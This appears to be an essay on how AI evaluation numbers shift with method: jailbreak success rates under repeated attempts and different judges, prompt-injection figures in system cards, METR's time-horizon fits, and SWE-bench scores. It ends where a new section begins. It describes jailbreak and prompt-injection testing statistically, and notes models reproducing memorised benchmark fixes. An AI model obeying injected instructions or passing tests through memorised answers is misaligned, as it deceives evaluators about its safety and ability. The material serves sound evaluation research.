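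Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, did a similar test on the same Llama 2 model with a different set of 50 unmodified requests. When they made each request once, none succeeded, whichever of three judges they used. They then made each request 100 times and counted the requests that succeeded at least once:

| Judge | Success rate after 100 attempts |
|---|---|
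| Looks only for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model that rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | About 42% |

Repetition seems to have produced real failures, but the measured size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Some responses with no refusal phrases were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

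The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On another model, Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that one method had a success rate of 64% and a second had 32% when the first could collect up to 25 responses per goal and the second only one. When each could collect up to five, the first method's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%.

This doesn't isolate the effect of the response limit, because the first method also went from five separate searches to one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim statistical significance, since they ran the experiment only once. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two comparisons would misjudge how stable the ranking is.

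### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are worth comparing if their estimands are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. A best-of-392 rate and a single-attempt rate fail the first condition even if the judge never makes a mistake.

Following the same procedure for every system doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If one model has trained on the test questions and another hasn't, the first will have an advantage. Some valid comparisons also require different procedures. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for example, researchers need one definition of toxicity but different ways of detecting it.

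A measurement can also fail because the "harmful" requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories that major AI companies' policies restrict. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first attempt, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Those figures could mean that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were too mild.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, did not violate the policies under any reasonable interpretation. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, been borderline for seven, and been clearly acceptable for two.

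Several of these requests asked whether the model *could* do something the policy prohibited, so a model could say yes or ask for more information without doing it. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. But only one of the ten requests was a clear violation, so those rates aren't good evidence that attackers could get around the ban.

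Nobody had matched the categories for difficulty, so a higher attack success rate for adult content than for crime might only mean that the adult-content requests were milder.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with comparable estimands and suitable requests, a judge's errors can make two equally safe systems look different. Two rates describe those errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. If the true attack success rate is a, the judge will on average report:

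expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed equally often and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The error rates in the table follow from the other figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected rate | 46% | 60% |

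For system B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge misses fewer real successes and raises more false alarms on B, so B looks 14 points less safe than A. If a paper reported only the judge's 80% accuracy, readers could not detect this.

Researchers who know both error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30/0.60, or 50%, for both systems. The correction works badly if TPR and FPR are close together, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies any error in estimating them. It also requires separate error rates for each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely check or report these.

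*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which an automated judge made more errors on one model's responses than on another's. OpenAI researchers compared the company's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to the judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of the attacks and Claude about 78.9%, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the models were equally safe. When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

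The automated judge had therefore understated Claude's resistance by about 11 points and o1's by 4.5. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated results from a published graph, so the counts may be slightly off. They think the OpenAI paper's overall conclusions hold because OpenAI also had larger internal tests.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite another case, in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

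A judge's false positives inflate the attack success rate more when an attacker has many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If those errors are independent, the model will appear to fail on about 40% of goals after 50 attempts at each, and 87% after 200. A judge's errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the increase smaller. Beyer and colleagues recommend accounting for the false positive rate in any attack that uses many attempts, and checking its apparent successes by hand where possible.

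### Changing only the judge

Erez and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects scores in Garak, a popular open-source scanner that tests models against many kinds of attack. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models and scored them twice, first with Garak's own judges, most of which search for set patterns, and then with a language model.

The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In one category they differed on 97%, so the scanner's result there depends almost entirely on the choice of judge.

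To estimate which verdicts were right, Erez and colleagues used another language model as a reference and instructed it to make several checks before deciding. Across the 22 categories, Garak's judges agreed with the reference model 72% of the time, and the first language model agreed with it 89% of the time. The reference model can be wrong too, but it matched one researcher's labels on 93% of a sample of 200 responses. Garak's pattern searches were more accurate than the first language model in four of the 22 categories. A majority vote among three language models didn't beat the best single one.

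Erez and colleagues say that vulnerability scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction, a range they based on how often the language-model judge and the reference model disagreed. This is probably an outer limit, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate.

The choice of judge can also change which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues tested each of eight attack methods with 50 requests on each of three models. Each percentage below is either one method's share of its 150 cases or the average across all eight methods.

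| Attack method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Specific and convincing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under two of the judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal, but they give the attacker nothing useful.

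The classifier recorded no successes in the fictional scenarios, while the third judge recorded 56, so the classifier isn't simply a more lenient version of that judge. Some of the differences in the table may come from how each procedure chose among several responses to the same request rather than from the final verdict.

### What the judge reads

In *HarmBench*, a standard set of harmful requests and tests, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the length at which researchers cut off a model's response could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They saw this effect with an older kind of judge that searches for refusal phrases. Earlier papers had cut responses off at different lengths.

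Mazeika and colleagues used deterministic sampling, so a longer response begins with the same words as the shorter one. The extra words can add a refusal phrase but can't remove one. If the judge looks for refusal phrases, allowing longer responses can therefore lower the success rate but can't raise it.

Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the effect of answer length on attack success rates reflects a real difference in harm, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. They suspect that the judge's error rate varies with length. If so, giving every model the same length limit makes scores easier to compare but doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens and also trained a judge that was less sensitive to length.

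Their new judge counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the code doesn't work. They chose this rule to separate a model's willingness to cause harm from its ability to do so. The third judge in Nguyen and colleagues' study counts only a specific and convincing answer. Both rules are reasonable, but a weak model that readily agrees to harmful requests but gives vague answers would look much less safe under the first rule.

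The same judge can also score the same response differently depending on which version of the request it is given, because it assesses whether the response fulfils that request. *SoK* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave HarmBench's judge stored responses to a single attack method, along with either the original harmful request or the disguised version that the attacker had sent. The resulting attack success rates differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

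### Small test sets

Papers often measure attack success rates on so few requests that chance alone could explain a sizeable difference between two rates. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some of the papers they reviewed used as few as 40 or 50 requests. With 20 successes out of 40, the interval would run from about 34% to 66%.

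A best-of-50 attack success rate on 100 requests may come from 5,000 responses, but it is still an average over only 100 requests. If those requests happen to be unusually easy, the rate will be too high no matter how many times researchers repeat each one.

The choice of judge can change attack success rates even when the sample is very large. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses from 25 models and ten attack methods. The two judges produced attack success rates that differed by up to 25 percentage points for some methods and 24 for some models.

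Beyer and colleagues accept that 50 requests can be enough to show that an attack nearly always works, and testing thousands would be too expensive for many academic groups. But a set that small is a problem when a paper uses it to claim that one defense is a few points better than another. If the paper also doesn't say which 50 requests it chose, other researchers have to rerun every method to make a fair comparison.

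### Attack rates in system cards

Companies report similar rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses at least three counting rules:

| Test | What the score counts |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of jailbreaks | Share of attacks that the model refused |
| Attackers that adapt over a conversation | Share of cases in which the model avoided unsafe help on all n attempts |
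| Prompt injection | Share of individual queries on which the attack failed |

Prompt injection means putting malicious instructions in front of an AI agent, often by hiding them in a web page or email that it will read. OpenAI reports that the rate of successful defense against these hidden attacks rose from 96.23% for an earlier model to 99.79% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the earlier model's result as a 3.77% attack success rate, which is equivalent to the 96.23% defense rate. The improvement is therefore an increase of less than four percentage points in successful defenses, or a 94% reduction in successful attacks.

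Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported on a prompt-injection test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without additional safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts.

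Anthropic's 78.6% figure allows 200 attempts, while the 0.21% success rate for attacks against Astra counts each query separately, so the two are not comparable. If repeated attempts are independent, a per-query rate of 0.21% is compatible with a best-of-200 rate anywhere from 0.21% to about 34%, depending on whether the successes are concentrated on a few goals or spread evenly.

If every case in Anthropic's test had a 17.8% chance of failing on each independent attempt, practically all of them would fail within 200 attempts. Only 78.6% did, which suggests that some cases were much harder to attack than others. Comparing Anthropic's 17.8% with OpenAI's 0.21% would remove the difference in the number of attempts, but the companies also used different attacks and tasks, and Opus 4.6 came out about seven months before Astra.

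Published summaries sometimes leave the denominator unclear. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 an attack success rate of 0.41% on a coding test, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, and adds "200 attempts/scenario". If 0.41% is a share of scenarios, Fable 5 resisted all 200 attempts in almost every scenario. If it is a share of attempts, there was an average of about 0.8 successes per scenario, so attacks could have succeeded at least once in as many as 82% of scenarios. Fable 5 has the lower figure on either reading, but someone deciding whether to let it work on untrusted code would want to know which is right.

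Even figures from one company can be hard to combine. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra doesn't refuse the other 8.5%, which is about 40 times the rate for prompt injection. The rates differ because the tests use different attacks and require different behavior from the model. OpenAI warns against treating scores from earlier system cards as directly comparable, since its policies, judges and test sets change over time.

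A shared external test would make attack success rates easier to compare if everyone used the same number of attempts. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5 model's result on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan as the best yet. OpenAI has also worked with Gray Swan to test Astra. But Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of attempts for its result, so readers can't tell from it whether the result describes one attempt or many.

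### The case for counting many attempts

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a best-of-k rate is a valid measure because an attacker who needs one harmful answer can keep asking. A model that refuses the first time but complies on the fiftieth hasn't stopped the attacker. In their tests, Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when each was made once, but around half succeeded within 100 attempts. They think a safety guarantee should cover the cumulative chance of failure, and recommend showing how the rate changes with the number of attempts.

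The objection seems right, and it doesn't conflict with Chouldechova and colleagues' criticism. They object to the published comparison of a best-of-392 rate with a single-attempt rate. The comparison could have been useful for understanding a persistent attacker if both attacks had received 392 attempts, or an attacker with only one chance if both had received one.

How many attempts to count depends partly on how the model is deployed. Beyer and colleagues note that sending many similar requests may be cheap for an attacker, but it also creates a pattern that a company can detect and block. A best-of-392 rate is therefore more relevant to a model that people can download and run privately than to an online service that limits suspicious accounts.

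Attackers also have to recognise a success. In a benchmark, the judge finds the one harmful answer among hundreds. A real attacker who lacks expertise might not be able to tell correct instructions from plausible but useless ones, so the best-of-k rate could overstate the danger. This matters less when success is obvious, such as when an attacker gets an agent to send them a password.

It is also unclear how many of the extra successes are real. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that repeated sampling exposes harmful behaviour that safety training has only made less likely, but acknowledge that it could just produce more incoherent answers that happen to pass the judge. Their manual estimate of 42% suggests that many of the successes are genuine, although one researcher made it without formal criteria.

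## METR's time horizon under different statistical choices

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of AI progress from the Berkeley nonprofit METR. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the results, so unlike an attack success rate, it also depends on the curve's shape.

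### From attempts to a horizon

The version of the task suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it generally uses an estimate. An AI agent then tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

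Models generally do worse on longer tasks. METR describes that decline with a logistic curve, which it fits separately for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, and the slope sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, while with a slope of 0.5 the length has to quadruple to halve them.

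METR's software chooses the h and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Some tasks belong to families of up to 20 similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task gets a weight of one quarter, and the family gets 4 in total. The family would get 16 if every task counted equally and 1 if every family did, so the weighting is a compromise between a micro average and a macro average. Removing it changes the horizons by less than 10%.

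Once the curve is fitted, a formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, which leaves h. For p = 0.8 it equals one quarter, so the slope matters a great deal. Take three hypothetical models with the same 50% horizon of two hours:

| Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted success on a one-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
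| 2 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 99.99% |
| 1 | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 120 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 91.6% |

Someone who wants reliable help with half-hour tasks could use either of the first two models but not the third. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80% imply a slope of about 0.6.

### The penalty on steep curves

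Until March 2026, when METR's code fitted h and b, it applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, so the fitted curves were flatter than the data supported. METR calls this a mistake, which makes it a bug rather than a choice of definition.

A penalty on the slope also moves the 50% horizon, because the curve has to stay close to the data while it flattens. Suppose the data clearly show that a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours with a slope of 1 and about 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.8. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change in slope shortens the horizon from 15 minutes to about 11.

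That matches what METR found. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons of both. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Older models' 50% horizons changed less, though their 80% horizons changed more.

The error grew as models improved because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the suite has many shorter and longer tasks, which fix the curve's position regardless of the penalty. Few tasks are longer than 12 hours, so when a model's horizon is that long, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends heavily on the slope, which the model's results on much shorter tasks help determine.

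### Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve, nine or seven hours

After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices that could affect its estimates. Most of its tests reused the recorded attempts and changed only the analysis. METR focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time and was therefore closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
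|---|---|
| Default | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | About 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

(The shared-slope figure is worked back from a percentage change that METR reports.)

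In the second row, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every short task. Its 50% horizon fell by three hours, which looks absurd because the changed results are strictly better than the model's actual results.

Failures on very short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% time horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success adds about ten times the penalty of a failure where it predicted 50%. A few such failures therefore flatten the whole curve, and because there are so few long tasks to constrain it, the flatter curve crosses 50% later. Without those failures, the curve can be steep again. The improvement did show up in the 80% horizon, which almost doubled to over two hours.

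The 50% horizon is therefore non-monotonic, like some versions of F1. In practice, this seems to be a problem only for models near the upper limit of the task suite, since Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and some didn't assume a logistic shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To see which fitted best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The version with one slope for all models, which isn't METR's default, had the lowest error on both measures used. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared that version with the default on 12 measures of predictive accuracy,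 and the shared slope was more accurate on 11.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out usually changes a 50% time horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of that drop came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

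Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at optimisation problems like these. The high scores are therefore probably genuine, and the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the time horizon.

### Errors in the human times

The task lengths are rough estimates. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably overestimates. These errors also weaken the measured relationship between length and success, which flattens the curve.

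One crude remedy is to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. METR also added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no errors. This gave the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table.

The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%. Encouragingly, though, it brought the estimates from four curves closer together. They had ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours, and now fall between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Some of the earlier spread may have come from differences in how the curves handle bad task lengths.

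How to combine several people's times is another judgement call. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors points out that an ordinary average would make the human times about 25% longer than the geometric mean does.

### Whether the choice of tasks matters more

METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices mostly leave the results within the published confidence intervals, and that task selection is a bigger source of uncertainty. The intervals reflect the uncertainty from task selection because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts. They often span a factor of two in each direction.

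The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wider still, at 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). An estimate can change a lot and stay inside an interval that wide. The changes that METR explored mostly lower recent 50% horizons, which suggests a bias and not just noise, and their effects can add up. With private tasks and adjusted task lengths, two of the alternative curves gave 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below the bottom of the interval. A reader who wants one number for Opus 4.6 has good reason to pick one nearer 8 hours than 12.

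METR is probably right about the tasks, though, because its estimates changed when it changed them. In January 2026, it expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

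METR moved to new testing software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences are noticeable, but METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

### Growth rates and starting dates

A choice that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate, because the doubling time depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. The doubling time can therefore vary much less across statistical choices than the horizons themselves.

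*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the trend by treating the human task times as uncertain. An error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people who attempted a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

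An error of a factor of 2.3 in the time horizon has a reassuringly small effect on forecasts. It equals 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 131 days, it changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

Errors that affect old and new models differently are more of a problem. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. METR has a similar worry about tasks that take eight hours or more. It has measured human times for only 5 of these 31 tasks, so a systematic error in the other 26 could distort the growth measured in the most recent models.

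The expanded suite was a differential shift of this kind, since it lowered the older models and raised the newer ones. METR's doubling times show the effect, along with an even larger one from the choice of starting date:

| Models included | Original suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

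The match in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. For models since 2023, METR describes progress as 20% more rapid with the new suite. The doubling time fell by about 20%, which means 26% more doublings per year.

With the expanded suite, a trend starting in 2019 gives a doubling time more than twice as long as one starting in 2024. Progress may have sped up, in which case both figures are correct for their respective periods. But a forecast that extends the trend for several years will depend far more on the start year than on the shape of the fitted curve.

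Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

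Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures, although some of the differences are small compared with their uncertainty. It substantially changed horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those estimates almost matched METR's chart, so the chart may measure general ability better than it measures task length.

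### A horizon based on human reliability

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, but its time horizon doesn't account for how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, argues that this omission makes the standard arbitrary. People also fail more often on longer tasks. The logistic curve for METR's human testers predicts that they would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks, so it seems odd to require 50% from an AI before calling it human-level.

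The post instead proposes defining a model's horizon as the length of the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's testers. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the testers. But human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so the two success curves crossed at about 4.5 hours, which is GPT-5's horizon under the new definition. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

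The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, so the crossing point approaches infinity as a model's slope gets close to the human one. Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40 on the post's scale, compared with 0.38 for people, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

The post warns against taking that figure literally and shows how much it depends on the testers' performance. METR believes its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If they had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% their curve implies, Opus 4.5's horizon would have been 35.9 minutes. That would have put it behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon would have fallen from 440 minutes to 39.4.

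The objection to a fixed 50% standard is a good one, since nobody knows how reliably people would complete much longer tasks of the same kind. But the proposed replacement depends on the data METR trusts least. With better-motivated testers, it could be a useful second measure, particularly while a model's slope is still far from the human one.

### What a horizon means, and the November 2026 update

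METR's "time horizon" measures tasks by how long they take people, though the name can be misread as how long an AI can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people with little background on the task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a two-hour task on METR's scale may take much less time for someone who knows the project.

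A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating an attempt would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

The January note adds that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It also says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current data, because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. The note treats the slope of the long-run trend as more important than any one model's horizon.

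By early 2026, time horizons were becoming hard to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded task suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published new estimates by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes them as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

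*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That looks like a sharp acceleration compared with the 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019, no change compared with the original suite's 109 days since 2024, and a slowdown compared with the expanded suite's 89 days.

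## Benchmark scores under different task counts and scoring rules

Most capability scores are simpler than a time horizon. The headline number is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right. That share can still change with the number of tasks, the rule for marking an answer correct and the number of attempts.

### GPT-5 on 477 of 500 tasks

SWE-bench Verified grades a coding agent's fixes by running hidden tests on them. It has 500 tasks, but developers haven't always used all of them. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic used all 500 for later releases. Epoch uses 484 in its own runs.

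OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 tasks. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the full set of 500. Because the two scores have different denominators, GPT-5's apparent 0.4-point lead is not a like-for-like comparison. The table adds the 23 omitted tasks to GPT-5's denominator.

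| Missing tasks that GPT-5 would solve | Solved out of 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357.3 | 71.5% |
| 15 | 372.3 | 74.5% |
| All 23 | 380.3 | 76.1% |

(No whole number of tasks out of 477 gives 74.9%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.)

The range is 4.6 points wide, more than ten times the gap between the models. GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 16 of the 23 missing tasks to stay ahead, a success rate of 70%, slightly below its rate on the other tasks. The published figures are not enough to determine which model was better. The range extends further below the reported score than above it, because a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks would lose more by failing all the missing ones than it would gain by solving them all.

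OpenAI left the tasks out because their official solutions didn't reliably pass on its machines. This was sensible, since a model's correct fix might have failed there too. Epoch dropped 16 tasks for similar reasons, such as tests that need network access or conflicting software versions. It calculated that leaving them out would change GPT-5 mini's result on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every other task and none of the 16, but models had already solved 11 of the 16 in at least one public run.

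By September 2025, OpenAI had fixed its setup and moved to all 500 tasks, as it explained in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 72.8% on the full set, below Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%. If adding the 23 missing tasks was the only change, GPT-5 solved about 7 of them. But for the August score, OpenAI used a prompt that told the model to check its solutions thoroughly, and it may have changed the prompt or tools by November, so the added tasks may not explain the whole drop.

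Both companies disclosed the mismatch. OpenAI listed the 23 tasks by name, and Anthropic noted that OpenAI's scores covered 477 problems. Anyone with Claude Opus 4.1's result on each task could use OpenAI's list to rescore the model on the same 477.

### Faulty tasks and memorised answers

OpenAI later found a bigger problem with the benchmark, which it described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests imported a function by a particular name, so a working fix that used any other name failed.

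The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it is a share of only the 138 difficult tasks. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of all tasks contained errors.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the maximum score would be 83.6% and the ranking would not change. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added it in a later version. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact wording for at least some tasks. The faulty tests therefore favor models trained on the answers, which makes them a differential shift.

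OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. GPT‑5.4 scored 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. Epoch now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and the testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores are so high. Claude Opus 5 leads the final results on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, from September 2026, with 97.0%.

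Claude Opus 5 passed 485 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. Either it had memorised a good deal, or many of those tasks were more solvable than the reviewers thought.

The denominator would matter even more for the current top seven models, which are within two points of each other. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so leaving out 23 tasks could give it any score from 96.9% to 100%, depending on which 23.

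### Three ways to mark the same exam

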